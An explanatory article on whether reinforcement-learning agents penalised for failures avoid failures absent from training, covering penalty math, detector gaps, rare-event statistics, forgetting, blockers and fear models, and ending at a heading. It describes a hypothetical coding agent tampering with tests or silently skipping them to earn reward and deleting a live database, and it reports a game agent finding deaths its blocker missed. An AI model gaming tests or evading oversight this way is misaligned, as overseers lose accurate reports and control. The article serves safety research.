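# Do agents trained on failure penalties avoid failures they never met in training?

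## What does it mean to train an agent on failure penalties?

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and the training procedure adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers train game-playing programs, robots and language models this way. A failure penalty is a negative score the program receives during training when it fails or misbehaves. A robot might lose a point for each collision.

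Designers can penalize an agent only for failures that happen during training and that a person or program detects. They also want the agent to avoid failures nobody recorded, and whether penalties achieve this depends a good deal on why those failures went unrecorded.

### The parts of the training loop

In a hypothetical example, a language model receives a bug report and a software project. It edits files, runs the project's tests and submits its work. It earns a reward of +1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The model can make the tests pass either by fixing the bug or by changing the tests, so the designers add a reviewer who inspects submissions and replaces the reward with −1 if they catch the model tampering with the tests.

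The model is the agent, which chooses actions. The project and the test-running software are its environment. One run from bug report to submission is an episode. The agent's policy is its way of behaving, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a mapping from states to actions. A language model's policy assigns a probability to each possible next step, given everything so far. The reviewer is a detector, meaning anything that flags misbehaviour during training.

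In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes the aim of training as finding the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards over an episode. This expectation is an average over the situations that occur in the environment and the actions the policy takes in them, weighted by their probability. A situation that never occurs in the training environment has a weight of zero, so the agent's behaviour there does not affect the quantity that training maximises.

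Penalties can be small. Murphy gives the case of a language model that learns to guess a secret number. A correct guess within four turns earns 1, running out of turns earns partial credit based on how close the last guess came, and an answer that can't be read as a number receives a penalty of 0.1. A few unreadable answers during training are acceptable. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reserves the word "catastrophic" for actions that a human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the very start of training. Hitting a pedestrian would be catastrophic in this sense, even for a learner driver. Ordinary penalties are poorly suited to catastrophes because the agent has to commit the failure to receive the penalty. The paper proposes penalising the attempt instead. A human blocks the dangerous action, substitutes a safe one and still gives the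 agent the negative reward.

### How a penalty changes behaviour

Penalties shift probabilities. In one of the simplest versions of the rule, the agent keeps a numerical preference for each action, and a higher preference means a higher probability. After the agent takes action *a* and receives reward *R*, the training procedure changes the preference for *a* by

α × (*R* − *b*) × (1 − π(*a*))

Here π(*a*) is the probability the policy gave the action, α is a small step size, and *b* is a baseline, usually the average of past rewards. The preferences for the other actions move in the opposite direction.

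Suppose the coding agent tampers 20% of the time and otherwise works honestly. The average reward is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1. One caught attempt changes the preference for tampering by 0.1 × (−1.5) × 0.8 = −0.12 and raises the preference for honest work by the same amount. The probability of tampering falls from 20% to about 16%.

This rule encourages an action if its reward is above the baseline and discourages it if the reward is below, so even a reward of 0 discourages an action when the average is 0.5. The agent receives the penalty only when it takes the action. As tampering becomes rarer, it is therefore penalised less often, and its probability shrinks without ever reaching zero.

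Modern agents use neural networks, in which one set of parameters produces the behaviour in every situation. An adjustment after an episode in one software project therefore changes behaviour in other projects too. If the policy were a lookup table with a separate row for each situation, a penalty would change behaviour only in the situation where it was given. Sharing parameters is the main way a penalty could prevent failures that the agent never met in training, but designers do not control how the change spreads. Suppose every caught case involved deleting a line from a file whose name begins with "test". The rules "do not weaken tests" and "do not edit files whose names begin with 'test'" would fit the training record equally well, but they would lead to different behaviour in a project that names its test files differently.

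Developers apply the same logic to language models, with whole answers in place of single actions. In a widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model produces several answers to the same prompt, and the average reward of those answers is the baseline, as *RM-R1* (2025) describes it. Each answer then gets a score called its advantage, for which *Two Birds with One Stone* (2026) gives the formula

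advantage = (reward of the answer − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. One further term limits how far a single update can usefully push a probability, and another discourages the model from drifting away from a reference version.

Suppose the coding agent makes eight attempts at one bug. Four fix it and earn +1, three fail and earn 0, and one tampers, is caught by the reviewer, and earns −1. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.70. The honest successes get an advantage of +0.90, the failures −0.54, and the tampering −1.98, so training discourages the tampering far more strongly than the ordinary failures. If the reviewer misses the tampering, that attempt also earns +1, the mean rises to 0.625, and its advantage is +0.77, the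 same as for a real fix. If none of the eight attempts had involved tampering, it would not have entered the calculation.

*RePO* (2025) points out that when all answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. A penalty therefore discourages tampering only when another attempt in the group earns a higher reward. If all eight attempts tamper and the reviewer catches all eight, the model doesn't learn from that group to avoid tampering.

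The method also doesn't single out the part of an attempt that caused the failure. In the implementation that Murphy describes, every word fragment in a turn gets the same advantage. When tampering is caught, the penalty therefore makes the sensible edits in that turn less likely too. Over many episodes, those edits become likely again because they also appear in attempts that earned reward.

### Learning from outcomes and predicting them

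The learning described so far is model-free, meaning that the agent tries actions and their outcomes adjust its policy directly. A model-based agent also has a model of its environment. In Murphy's account, it first learns to predict the state and reward that will follow an action, then uses those predictions to work out a policy.

The difference between model-free and model-based agents could be large when it comes to avoiding failures. Saunders and colleagues note that a model-free agent without prior knowledge avoids a catastrophic action only if it has tried that action or a similar one. A model-based agent could in principle explore only the safe parts of its world, learn how that world works, and infer which actions would be disastrous without trying them. They compare this to chemists, who know to avoid contact with certain substances that no human has ever been exposed to.

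The chemist, though, knows both what the substance would do to the body and that this would be bad. A model-based agent needs both kinds of knowledge too. Suppose the coding agent correctly predicts that a command will empty a company's database. If it learned its reward predictions from episodes in which nobody lost data, it has no learned reason to avoid the command. Either the designers have to tell it that losing data is bad, or it has to generalise from penalties for something else.

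Language models are hard to place on either side of this distinction. GRPO is model-free, since it adjusts the policy from sampled outcomes. But before GRPO starts, the language model has already trained on a great deal of human text, which describes many dangers and identifies them as dangers. The model may therefore have information about a failure for which it was never penalized, but it may not use that information to avoid the failure.

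### Three ways for a failure to be unseen

"Unseen" can mean that the agent never met the situation, that it never met the danger, or that the detector missed the misbehaviour. People tend to confuse these meanings, but the remedies are quite different.

**A known danger in a new place** is a kind of danger that drew penalties in training but now appears in a situation absent from training. For example, the reviewer has repeatedly caught the coding agent deleting failing checks from Python test files. After training, the agent gets its first Java project and deletes a failing check there. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, accept that an agent will not perform perfectly in an unfamiliar environment, and ask whether it can at least avoid the dangers it already encountered. The natural remedy is to vary the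 training situations. If the agent had received penalties for the same misdeed in ten languages, the penalized cases would have tampering in common, but not the details of Python. The question arises because, as Kenton and colleagues observe, exposing an agent to a wide enough range of situations is often impractical.

**A new kind of danger** is one that never occurred in training in any form. The coding agent trained on copies of projects that had no connection to live systems. A customer then gives it access to a working database. A test fails because of old records in that database, and the agent deletes them. Training penalized tampering with tests, but no penalty concerned lost data, and training in more programming languages would not have helped. The designers need a way to make the danger occur in training, an agent that can foresee it, or an outside safeguard, such as a rule that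 a person must approve deletions.

**Undetected misbehaviour** did occur in training, but drew no penalty because nothing flagged it. The reviewer reads only the test files. During training the agent sometimes adds a line to a settings file that tells the test-running software to skip the failing test. The tests pass, the reviewer sees nothing wrong, and the agent earns +1. This is worse than having no training on the misbehaviour, because the reward encourages it, as the eight attempts above showed. Fixing it requires changing the detector or the rewards that depend on it. The reviewer could read the settings files too, or the reward could be set so that it does not go up when a test silently stops running.

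Fixing one of these problems can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Training on more varied projects with the same reviewer produces more episodes in which the agent earns +1 for skipping a test through the settings file. A better reviewer doesn't help with the database, because training never included a database deletion for it to catch. Deliberately including databases and deletions in training is the right approach to new dangers, but it produces penalties only where a detector recognises the deletion as a failure.

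The distinction between a familiar failure in a new place and a new kind of failure is less firm than these examples suggest. Suppose an agent never skipped tests through the settings file during training but did so afterwards. This could be a new kind of misbehaviour or the old kind (making a test stop testing) in a new file, depending on how broadly one describes the old kind. A person would probably choose the broad description, but the network may not group the cases that way. The outcome depends on whether its parameters treat the two cases alike.

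### Rare failures and failures outside the distribution

The training distribution is the range of situations the agent meets in training and how often it meets each one. A failure can be missing from the training record for either of two reasons, and the record alone is not enough to tell which.

In the live database example, suppose first that the training projects come from a huge public collection, and that one project in a million contains working credentials for somebody's database. If training uses 100,000 episodes, each on a project drawn at random, there is about a 90% chance that no such project comes up. The situation is rare but within the training distribution, so a long enough run would reach it. The designers could make it come up sooner by drawing such projects more often.

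Suppose instead that training takes place in a sealed environment where the agent can't reach any database. The probability is then exactly zero, and a run a thousand times as long wouldn't change that. The situation is out of distribution. To bring it into training, the designers have to change the environment, which requires someone to think of databases. In both cases the training record would most likely show no lost data.

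A situation can also be new to the agent without being out of distribution. Kenton and colleagues train their agents on one set of environments and test them on a separate set, with both drawn at random from the same source. This is a milder test than the move from Python to Java. An agent that passes it has done more than memorise its training environments, but it may still fail when the source changes.

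A failure can be rare because the environment seldom allows it or because the agent seldom chooses it. Every project has a settings file, so a coding agent can always skip a test, but its policy might do so only once in a million steps. This rarity is not stable, because the mix of situations and actions shifts as an agent learns, as Saunders and colleagues note. A more capable coding agent will get further into difficult projects and find options that its earlier versions never reached.

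Undetected misbehaviour can be common. The coding agent could have skipped tests in one episode out of five, in ordinary projects. Sampling more episodes from the same projects would produce more skipped tests without detecting them, and a search for unfamiliar situations would miss them because the projects are ordinary.

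## How much can a penalty teach about a failure that is rare or absent in training?

A penalty teaches the agent nothing if the failure it punishes never occurs during training. If no training episode includes a deleted database, the agent learns the same thing whether the penalty for deleting one is −1 or −1,000. It may still avoid deleting databases for other reasons, such as penalties for similar failures.

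### The chance that a failure never appears

Suppose each training episode has a small probability *p* of containing a particular failure, independently of the other episodes. One episode passes without the failure with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* episodes in a row pass without it with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a failure happens once in 100,000 episodes, a training run of 10,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing no examples to penalise. If the developers then deploy the agent for 10 million episodes and the failure rate stays the same, they should expect about 100 failures. For a small failure rate *p* and *n* training episodes, the chance of seeing no failures in training depends almost entirely on *np*, the expected number of failures. That chance is 90% when *np* is 0.1, 37% when it is 1 and 5% when it is 3.

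The same formula applies to deployment. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) defines a query's risk as the probability that the model answers it harmfully, and calculates how likely it is that at least one of *n* deployed queries has a risk above some threshold. The answer is 1 minus the *n*th power of the probability that a random query's risk is at or below the threshold. If one query in 10,000 is above it, a test with 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of including such a query, while 50,000 deployed queries will almost certainly include one.

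Penalizing a failure once is usually not enough either. For the coding agent that tampers with tests 20% of the time, one penalty lowers the probability to about 16%. With the same step size and the average reward held at 0.5, it takes twelve penalties to bring it below 1%. If the agent could tamper in only one episode out of 20,000, it would start out tampering in one out of 100,000. Counting only the penalties, and assuming nothing carries over from other situations, the twelve would then take about 6.6 million episodes on average. The last one alone would take about 1.7 million, because by then the agent seldom tampers even when it can. Fewer repetitions are needed if the penalty is larger, but the failure still has to happen before it can be penalized.

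### What a clean record shows

Developers who have watched *n* episodes without a failure often want to know how high the failure rate could still be. If the failure rate is *p* and episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* episodes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Developers can then say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*, because if it were higher, *n* episodes without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

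After 10,000 episodes without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would produce 3,000 failures over 10 million deployed episodes. To lower that upper limit to one failure in 10 million episodes, developers would need 30 million episodes without a failure.

The rule also assumes that the detector would have flagged any failure. If its recall is 50%, a clean record bounds only the rate of detected failures, and the bound on all failures doubles to 6/*n*. If the detector can't recognise a kind of failure, a clean record gives no bound on it. The rule assumes a fixed agent too, so episodes from the training run don't strictly qualify. It is sounder to stop training and run new episodes with the finished policy.

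Measuring how close the agent came to failing can give a somewhat better estimate than counting failures. A language model might refuse a dangerous request in every sampled answer and still have a small, measurable probability of complying. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used such probabilities from 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries. Extrapolating from the highest observed risks gave a mean absolute error of 1.67 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 2.37 when assuming that the risks follow a log-normal curve. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the extrapolation error was about 1.2 to 1.5. The forecasts therefore still miss by a sizeable factor, but a rough estimate is still useful when nobody has seen the failure. They also apply only if the deployment queries resemble the evaluation queries.

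### Estimating the failure modes still unseen

The rule of three deals with one failure at a time. But a coding agent can fail in hundreds of ways, and its developers may want to know how often it will fail in a way that is missing from their records. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out an estimate for this type of problem. Here, it is the number of failure modes that appeared exactly once divided by the number of episodes.

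If 25 failure modes each appeared once in 10,000 training episodes, the chance that the next episode shows an unseen mode is about 25/10,000, or 0.25%. If the agent and its situations stay the same, 10 million deployed episodes would include about 25,000 failures of kinds that were never penalized in training. The estimate uses only the modes that appeared exactly once, so it would be zero if each of the 25 modes had appeared 40 times.

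The estimate follows from the chance of seeing a mode exactly once. For a mode with probability *p*, that chance in *n* episodes is *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). Dividing by *n* leaves *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which is the mode's probability multiplied by the chance that *n* − 1 episodes pass without it. Summing this over all modes gives the expected probability of meeting a mode that was absent from the first *n* − 1 episodes. When *n* is large, this probability is nearly the same after *n* episodes.

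Software testers have a very similar problem, and *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to it. Böhme ran AFL, a program that feeds software millions of semi-random inputs to try to make it crash, on a widely used image library, and treated each path through the code as a species to be discovered. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the library had not crashed, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. Because a crash also counted as a new species, this was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would crash the library. After another 12 hours, when the total had reached 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to about 8 in 10 million.

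A related formula estimates how many species remain undiscovered. It squares the number of species seen once and divides by double the number seen twice. At the 12-hour mark, with 70 paths seen twice, this gives about 1,430 undiscovered paths beyond the 4,944 already found. For a coding agent with 25 failure modes seen once and 10 seen twice, it would give about 31 unseen modes.

All of this assumes that episodes are drawn from one unchanging distribution, and training violates that assumption. Penalties suppress failure modes that have already appeared, while the agent's growing skill makes new ones possible. In one example from Böhme's own data, the fuzzer AFL had exercised 70.5% of the library's statements after ten minutes, and the statistical forecast for fifteen minutes was 71.7%. The actual figure was 83.3%, because AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that proved interesting. *Estimating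 Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias, meaning that the probability of discovering a specific error rises as the search goes on, and introduces new estimators to handle it. A reinforcement learning agent also adapts, but towards reward, so its chance of hitting an unseen failure could rise or fall.

Deployment can also differ from training. Böhme restricts the statistical claims to inputs that the testing program can generate. In a sealed training environment the agent can't delete a live database, so the deletion is never counted among the modes seen once, and the estimate stays low however dangerous deployment is. Misbehaviour that the detector misses is also left out of the count. What counts as one mode is somewhat arbitrary too. Developers who record every tampered file type separately will find more modes that appeared once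 than developers who group them together, and their estimate will be higher.

### Why the effect of a penalty fades

Suppose the failure did occur, the agent received its penalties, and it stopped failing. It may start again later. An agent that avoids a failure no longer produces examples of it, so nothing in the new training data discourages it, while updates for other purposes keep changing the same neural network. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting. (The word "catastrophic" refers here to the severity of the forgetting, and has nothing to do with catastrophes in the sense of unacceptable failures.)

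*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes how a deep Q-network (DQN) can forget failures it has learned to avoid. A DQN predicts the total future reward of each available action and normally picks the one with the highest prediction. It trains on random samples from a replay buffer of past experience, which usually holds only the most recent steps. When the agent becomes careful, safe experience gradually replaces the failures in the buffer. If the buffer holds a million steps and the failure now happens once in 10 million, the buffer contains no failures about 90% of the time. Keeping all past experience only delays the problem, because failures become an ever smaller share of the data. An agent that stored its predictions in a table, with a separate entry for each situation, wouldn't forget in this way.

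Lipton and colleagues built a very easy game to demonstrate the effect. The player stands on a hill and can step left or right. Standing higher earns more reward, but stepping over the top edge is fatal. A good policy is to step right when below some height and left when above it. The DQN quickly learned such a policy, but with further training it switched to always stepping right, and fell. In the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the DQN's failure rate also settled at a constant level above zero.

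In that game the reward pulls the agent towards the edge, and the penalty may have been too small to outweigh it. Saunders and colleagues ruled out this explanation in a different game, Pong, in which a paddle returns a ball. They defined a catastrophe as the paddle coming near the bottom of the screen, and made the penalty larger than any total reward the agent could earn in an episode. An agent that received this penalty, but whose actions nobody blocked, learned to avoid the forbidden zone most of the time, but its rate of catastrophes levelled off above zero.

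To find out why, they measured how often an agent attempted catastrophes while an automatic safeguard stopped every attempt and the penalties continued. The agent chose its actions partly at random, so it might have been entering the zone by chance, or it might have been forgetting what it had learned. To test these explanations, they made the agent always take its most probable action and, separately, switched off learning.

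| How the agent chose actions | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | On | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable action | On | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Partly at random | Off | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | Off | 0 (0) |

The rate was higher when the randomness was removed while the agent was still learning. Switching off learning cut the rate by three quarters, and doing both brought it to zero. Saunders and colleagues conclude that forgetting was the main cause. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. That may explain the surprising 0.079, because an agent that always takes its most probable action will repeat a bad action whenever that action is the most probable, until an update corrects it.

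Stopping the learning may be an easy solution for a finished product. But because the probability of failure swings so widely during learning, the result depends heavily on when the developers stop. If they stop when the probability is high, it stays high. And if they see no failures in n episodes, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to about 3/n at 95% confidence.

### Replacing the penalty with a permanent safeguard

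Saunders and colleagues mainly studied the automatic safeguard used in these experiments. A person watched the agent play a slowed-down version of Pong for about four hours and blocked every attempted catastrophe. A separate neural network then learned to imitate the person's blocking decisions and took over permanently, so it didn't matter if the agent forgot the penalties.

Oversight worked for simple catastrophes. In Pong the catastrophe was entering a forbidden zone, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own barriers. Agents with oversight learned to play both games well without causing any catastrophes, whereas agents without it caused more than ten thousand in each game. The Pong blocker also stopped every attempt by agents it had not been trained on, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

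The blocker did worse in Road Runner, a game in which a coyote chases the player's bird. The catastrophe was dying on the first level. The agent had an incentive to die there, because dying at the right moment let it replay part of the level and collect more points than it could on the next one. The blocker caught the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen into the right-hand corner and let the coyote catch it there. These deaths looked unlike the ones in the blocker's training examples, and the blocker failed to stop them. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

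Saunders and colleagues then checked the blocker's 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without oversight. The remaining deaths suggest a general weakness. The blocker learns from examples, just as the agent does. If an unfamiliar way of failing earns more reward, the agent's ordinary trial and error is in effect a search for cases the blocker misjudges.

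The human labour is a further obstacle. Saunders and colleagues give the time a person must spend as

time = (time per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed)

In Pong, the blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes to learn that the paddle should stay away from the bottom of the screen. The person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, and one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so collecting the examples took a little over four hours. It took so little time only because an untrained agent often enters the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames the agent had become careful, and only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of uninterrupted watching.

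A well-behaved agent rarely produces examples of bad behaviour, so collecting them takes a long time. Saunders and colleagues suggest that agents could seek out catastrophes early on to produce these examples sooner.

### Keeping a record of danger

Lipton and colleagues take a cheaper route, in which the agent keeps the examples it already has. Alongside the DQN they train a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the states just before it go into a danger store, and earlier states from the same episode go into a safe store. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both. Danger therefore makes up half of its training data no matter how rare catastrophes have become. When the DQN updates its prediction for an action, it aims for

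reward + best predicted future reward − λ × *F*(next state)

where *F* is the fear model's probability and λ sets how heavily fear counts. The agent pays a cost for approaching danger even when the catastrophe itself has long disappeared from the replay buffer.

On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. How far ahead the fear model predicted failure mattered. In pole balancing, agents did badly when the model warned them only five steps before the pole fell, which was too late to recover, so Lipton and colleagues extended the warning period to 20 steps. Training the DQN more often on its stored catastrophes brought no improvement, so the benefit seems to come mostly from the early warning.

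The results on Atari games were less clear. In Asteroids, the agent with a fear model lost fewer lives and scored higher than the ordinary DQN. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it scored higher but died about as often. Lipton and colleagues suspect that it found a way of playing that earned enough points to make up for the deaths. This is possible because a fear model adds a penalty to dangerous states, which a large enough reward can still outweigh.

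They prove that the fear model reduces reward only slightly if a good policy rarely needs to go near danger. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an ideal policy enters danger states with probability at most ε, the fear model lowers average reward by at most λε. Some jobs won't meet this condition. Their example of a hidden danger is a robot barber whose reward rises as the shave gets closer, until it cuts the customer, and a good shave may require staying close to that point.

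The fear model can recognise states that resemble earlier danger, but it learns only from catastrophes that happened and were identified as catastrophes. It preserves what the agent has learned from penalties and gives earlier warning, but it has no examples of a new kind of danger.

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, use a simple list of catastrophic actions. When an agent takes such an action, the program records the action and the situation, and from then on forbids that action in that situation. Later training cannot erase the entry. Several agents can share one list, so they avoid repeating each other's mistakes.

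They tested this in a grid world where an agent walks to a goal and some squares may contain lava. About 94% of episodes had no lava, but there were about 2 × 10^25 possible arrangements of it, most of them extremely rare. Stepping into lava cost 1,000 points and reaching the goal earned 10. Only the agent with the list converged on the best route. It never repeated a mistake, while every other method repeated at least one within the first 200 episodes. After repeated large penalties, several of the other methods settled on hardly moving. One cautious method made fewer mistakes than the agent with the list because it moved so little. When ten agents shared a list, they found the best route about ten times faster than agents with separate lists.

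Shperberg and colleagues designed their experiment to prevent generalisation from one arrangement of lava to another, so it measures only memory. This suits the purpose of their method but also gives the method an advantage. Its list of past mistakes works only where exact situations recur, the mistakes fit in memory, and the agent learns which action caused the disaster. That action can be hard to identify in a car crash, where the decisive error may have come many seconds before the impact. A coding agent almost never sees the same project in exactly the same state twice, so a literal list would rarely apply.

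A neural network trained on the list could cover similar situations, but Shperberg and colleagues point out that it could also forbid safe actions and allow listed mistakes to recur. They suggest combining the network with the list. Even a perfect list, though, gains each entry only after that catastrophe has happened once. The Good-Turing estimate gives the probability that the next episode brings an unlisted one. If 25 failure modes each occurred exactly once in 10,000 episodes, that probability would be about 0.25%, even with every known mode on the list.

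### Forgetting in language models

Developers typically teach a language model to refuse harmful requests, and then they or their customers train it further on something else, such as mathematics or customer service. The later data may contain no harmful requests. As with the careful Pong agent, nothing in the new data then supports the old behaviour, while the shared parameters continue to change. The parallel isn't exact, because refusal training often uses demonstrations as well as penalties.

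*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the problem as forgetting, and notes that further training can weaken refusals even when the new data are harmless. The obvious remedy is to mix some safety examples into the later training, much as the fear model keeps stored examples of danger. But *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that with too many safety examples, the model begins to refuse harmless questions too, and that the extra data make training more expensive.

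How much a model forgets seems to depend heavily on the kind of later training. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful prompts before and after further training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, raised the share of harmful answers by about 25 percentage points. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, mostly mathematics, lowered it by about 3 points.

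The averages make reinforcement learning look somewhat safer than it is, because they include models that had little safety behaviour to lose. One of these, a mathematics model, gave harmful answers to 63% of the prompts in the largest set before the extra training. It is fairer to compare versions of a single model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that had already received instruction training. On the largest set, it gave harmful answers to 9.9% of prompts before the extra training, 15.7% after reinforcement learning, and 27.5% and 50.3% after supervised fine-tuning by two other groups. On the four smaller sets, reinforcement learning made little difference to this model. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to preserve safety better than supervised fine-tuning, but the claim that it leaves safety untouched is too strong.

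Cho and colleagues also offer a theory. When reinforcement learning discourages drift from a reference model, the known ideal solution keeps the reference model's possible lines of reasoning but gives more weight to those that earn reward. If earning reward is statistically independent of being safe, this reweighting leaves average safety unchanged. If unsafe reasoning tends to earn more reward, average safety declines by an amount that depends on how strongly the two are correlated.

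However, the proof concerns the ideal solution, which real training only approximates. Developers usually calculate the drift term on the prompts they train on. If those are all mathematics problems, the term does not directly restrain the model's answers to harmful requests, which can still change because they depend on the same parameters that training adjusts. This could explain the rise from 9.9% to 15.7%, though Cho and colleagues don't test it.

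Another approach is to prepare for the forgetting in advance. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) changes the original safety training to look for a policy whose safety reward stays high even after the policy shifts somewhat. Mistral and Qwen models trained this way were then fine-tuned on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. With a suitable setting, the safety reward held up better in both models as they moved away from their starting point. This makes existing safety behaviour more durable during later training, but developers still have to produce that behaviour first.

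## Do agents avoid a familiar danger in an unfamiliar place?

Often they don't, especially if they trained in only a few environments. An agent can avoid lava in every training environment and then walk into it in a new one. Neural networks do apply what they learned to new situations, but what they learned may differ from what the designers intended.

### How a penalty spreads

In a DQN, let *x* stand for one action in one situation, and *Q*(*x*) for the future reward that the network predicts. If experience suggests that the right value is *y*, the training procedure changes the network's parameters by

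α × (*y* − *Q*(*x*)) × ∇*Q*(*x*)

Here α is the step size, and the gradient ∇*Q*(*x*) is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, showing how strongly that parameter affects the prediction. Because every situation uses the same parameters, the prediction for a different case *x*′ also changes. For a small step, it changes by about

α × (*y* − *Q*(*x*)) × ⟨∇*Q*(*x*), ∇*Q*(*x*′)⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If it is positive, a penalty at *x* also makes the action at *x*′ look worse. If it is zero, the penalty has no effect at *x*′. If it is negative, the penalty makes the action at *x*′ look better, even if that action is just as dangerous.

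In the simplest network, the prediction is a sum of weights, one for each feature present, so the gradient is a list of which features are present. Suppose an agent steps left into lava and receives −1 after predicting 0, with a step size of 0.1. If the only feature present is "this move leads into lava", this one update lowers the prediction by 0.1 for every move into lava, wherever the lava is.

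Now suppose the network has no such feature, and the features present are "the agent is in the third column" and "there is a wall above". A move into lava in the first column, with no wall above, shares neither feature, so its prediction stays the same. A safe move in the third column, below a wall, shares both, so its prediction falls by 0.2, and the agent becomes more wary of that safe move but no more wary of the lava in the first column.

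Varied training helps because incidental features stop predicting the penalty. If the agent crosses the third column safely in most layouts, those episodes push the column's weight back up, while moves into lava always push the lava weight down. A real network has to learn its features as well as their weights, and its gradients change during training, so designers usually can't predict how far a penalty will spread.

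An agent also can't learn to recognise a danger it can't perceive. In their lava experiment, Shperberg and colleagues hid the lava from the agents to prevent generalisation. They wanted lava on two neighbouring squares to stand for unrelated dangers, such as a dog running in front of a car and a patch of ice.

### Moving the lava by one square

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested agents that had trained on only one layout. Its gridworlds are small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In the lava world, the agent has to get past a lake of lava to a goal worth 50 points. It loses 1 point for each step and 50 for stepping into lava, which also ends the episode. After the agents were trained, the researchers moved the bridge across the lava up or down by one square.

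After a million training steps, Rainbow, an improved DQN, averaged −72.5 points in the altered layouts, and A2C, which adjusts action probabilities directly, averaged −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. An agent that dies on its third step scores −53, and one that runs out of time after 100 steps scores −100, so these averages suggest the agents rarely reached the goal.

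The agents could see the change, since their observations listed the contents of every square. But a fixed sequence of moves had earned as much reward in training as watching for lava would have, so training didn't favor watching. Leike and colleagues suggest that an agent could pass the test by sensing the lava and steering around it, or by choosing a route that kept as far as possible from the lava in the training layout. The cautious route protects against small changes that the agent doesn't notice, but it won't help if the lava moves a long way.

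Leike and colleagues deliberately used a single training layout. They point out that an agent trained on many versions of the lava world could pass without very strong generalisation.

### Training on more layouts

Kenton and colleagues ran that easier test and found that agents still failed. Each gridworld had 5 × 5 squares, including one lava square and one goal. Reaching the goal earned +1, stepping into lava earned −1, and running out of time after 50 steps earned 0. In one version the agent saw the whole map, and in another it started with a partial view and uncovered the rest by moving. The agents trained on up to 1,000 environments until their performance stopped improving, then had one attempt at each unseen environment, with no further learning.

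After training on 1,000 environments, an ordinary DQN still walked into lava in some new ones. Agents that failed to reach the goal often died in the lava rather than running out of time. Showing the agent the whole map helped it solve more environments but made little difference to how often it died.

Kenton and colleagues then tried several modifications, two of which show how the failures can arise. The first was an ensemble of nine DQNs trained independently from different random starting parameters. The agent averaged their predictions and took the action with the highest average. In one example, a single network would have moved left into the lava, but averaging all nine led to a safe move. Networks trained separately may rely on different incidental features, so their mistakes partly cancel out.

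The second modification was a blocker like the one in Saunders and colleagues' experiments, except that it learned from recorded catastrophes instead of from a person's decisions. When the blocker blocked an action in a new environment, the agent tried its next choice. If every action was blocked, the episode ended.

Both modifications significantly reduced catastrophes, even with very few training environments, but did not eliminate them. With more than 100 training environments, the blocker also made the agent reach the goal less often, possibly because it stopped too many safe moves. The paper's more detailed results show this drop, although the Oxford research group OATML writes in a blog post about the work that the modifications did not harm the success rate.

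Averaging several networks makes sense because a limited set of training environments is consistent with several rules, and an agent that relies on one network acts on a single guess about which rule applies. *Generalizing from a few environments* gives the agent a map, but the map alone doesn't settle which rule is right. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) describes this as implicit partial observability, meaning that with few training conditions, even a fully visible environment behaves as though part of it were hidden.

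More training environments may be enough in a world this simple. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents generalised perfectly in similar gridworlds after training on 10,000 environments.

### When the fatal action comes before the harm

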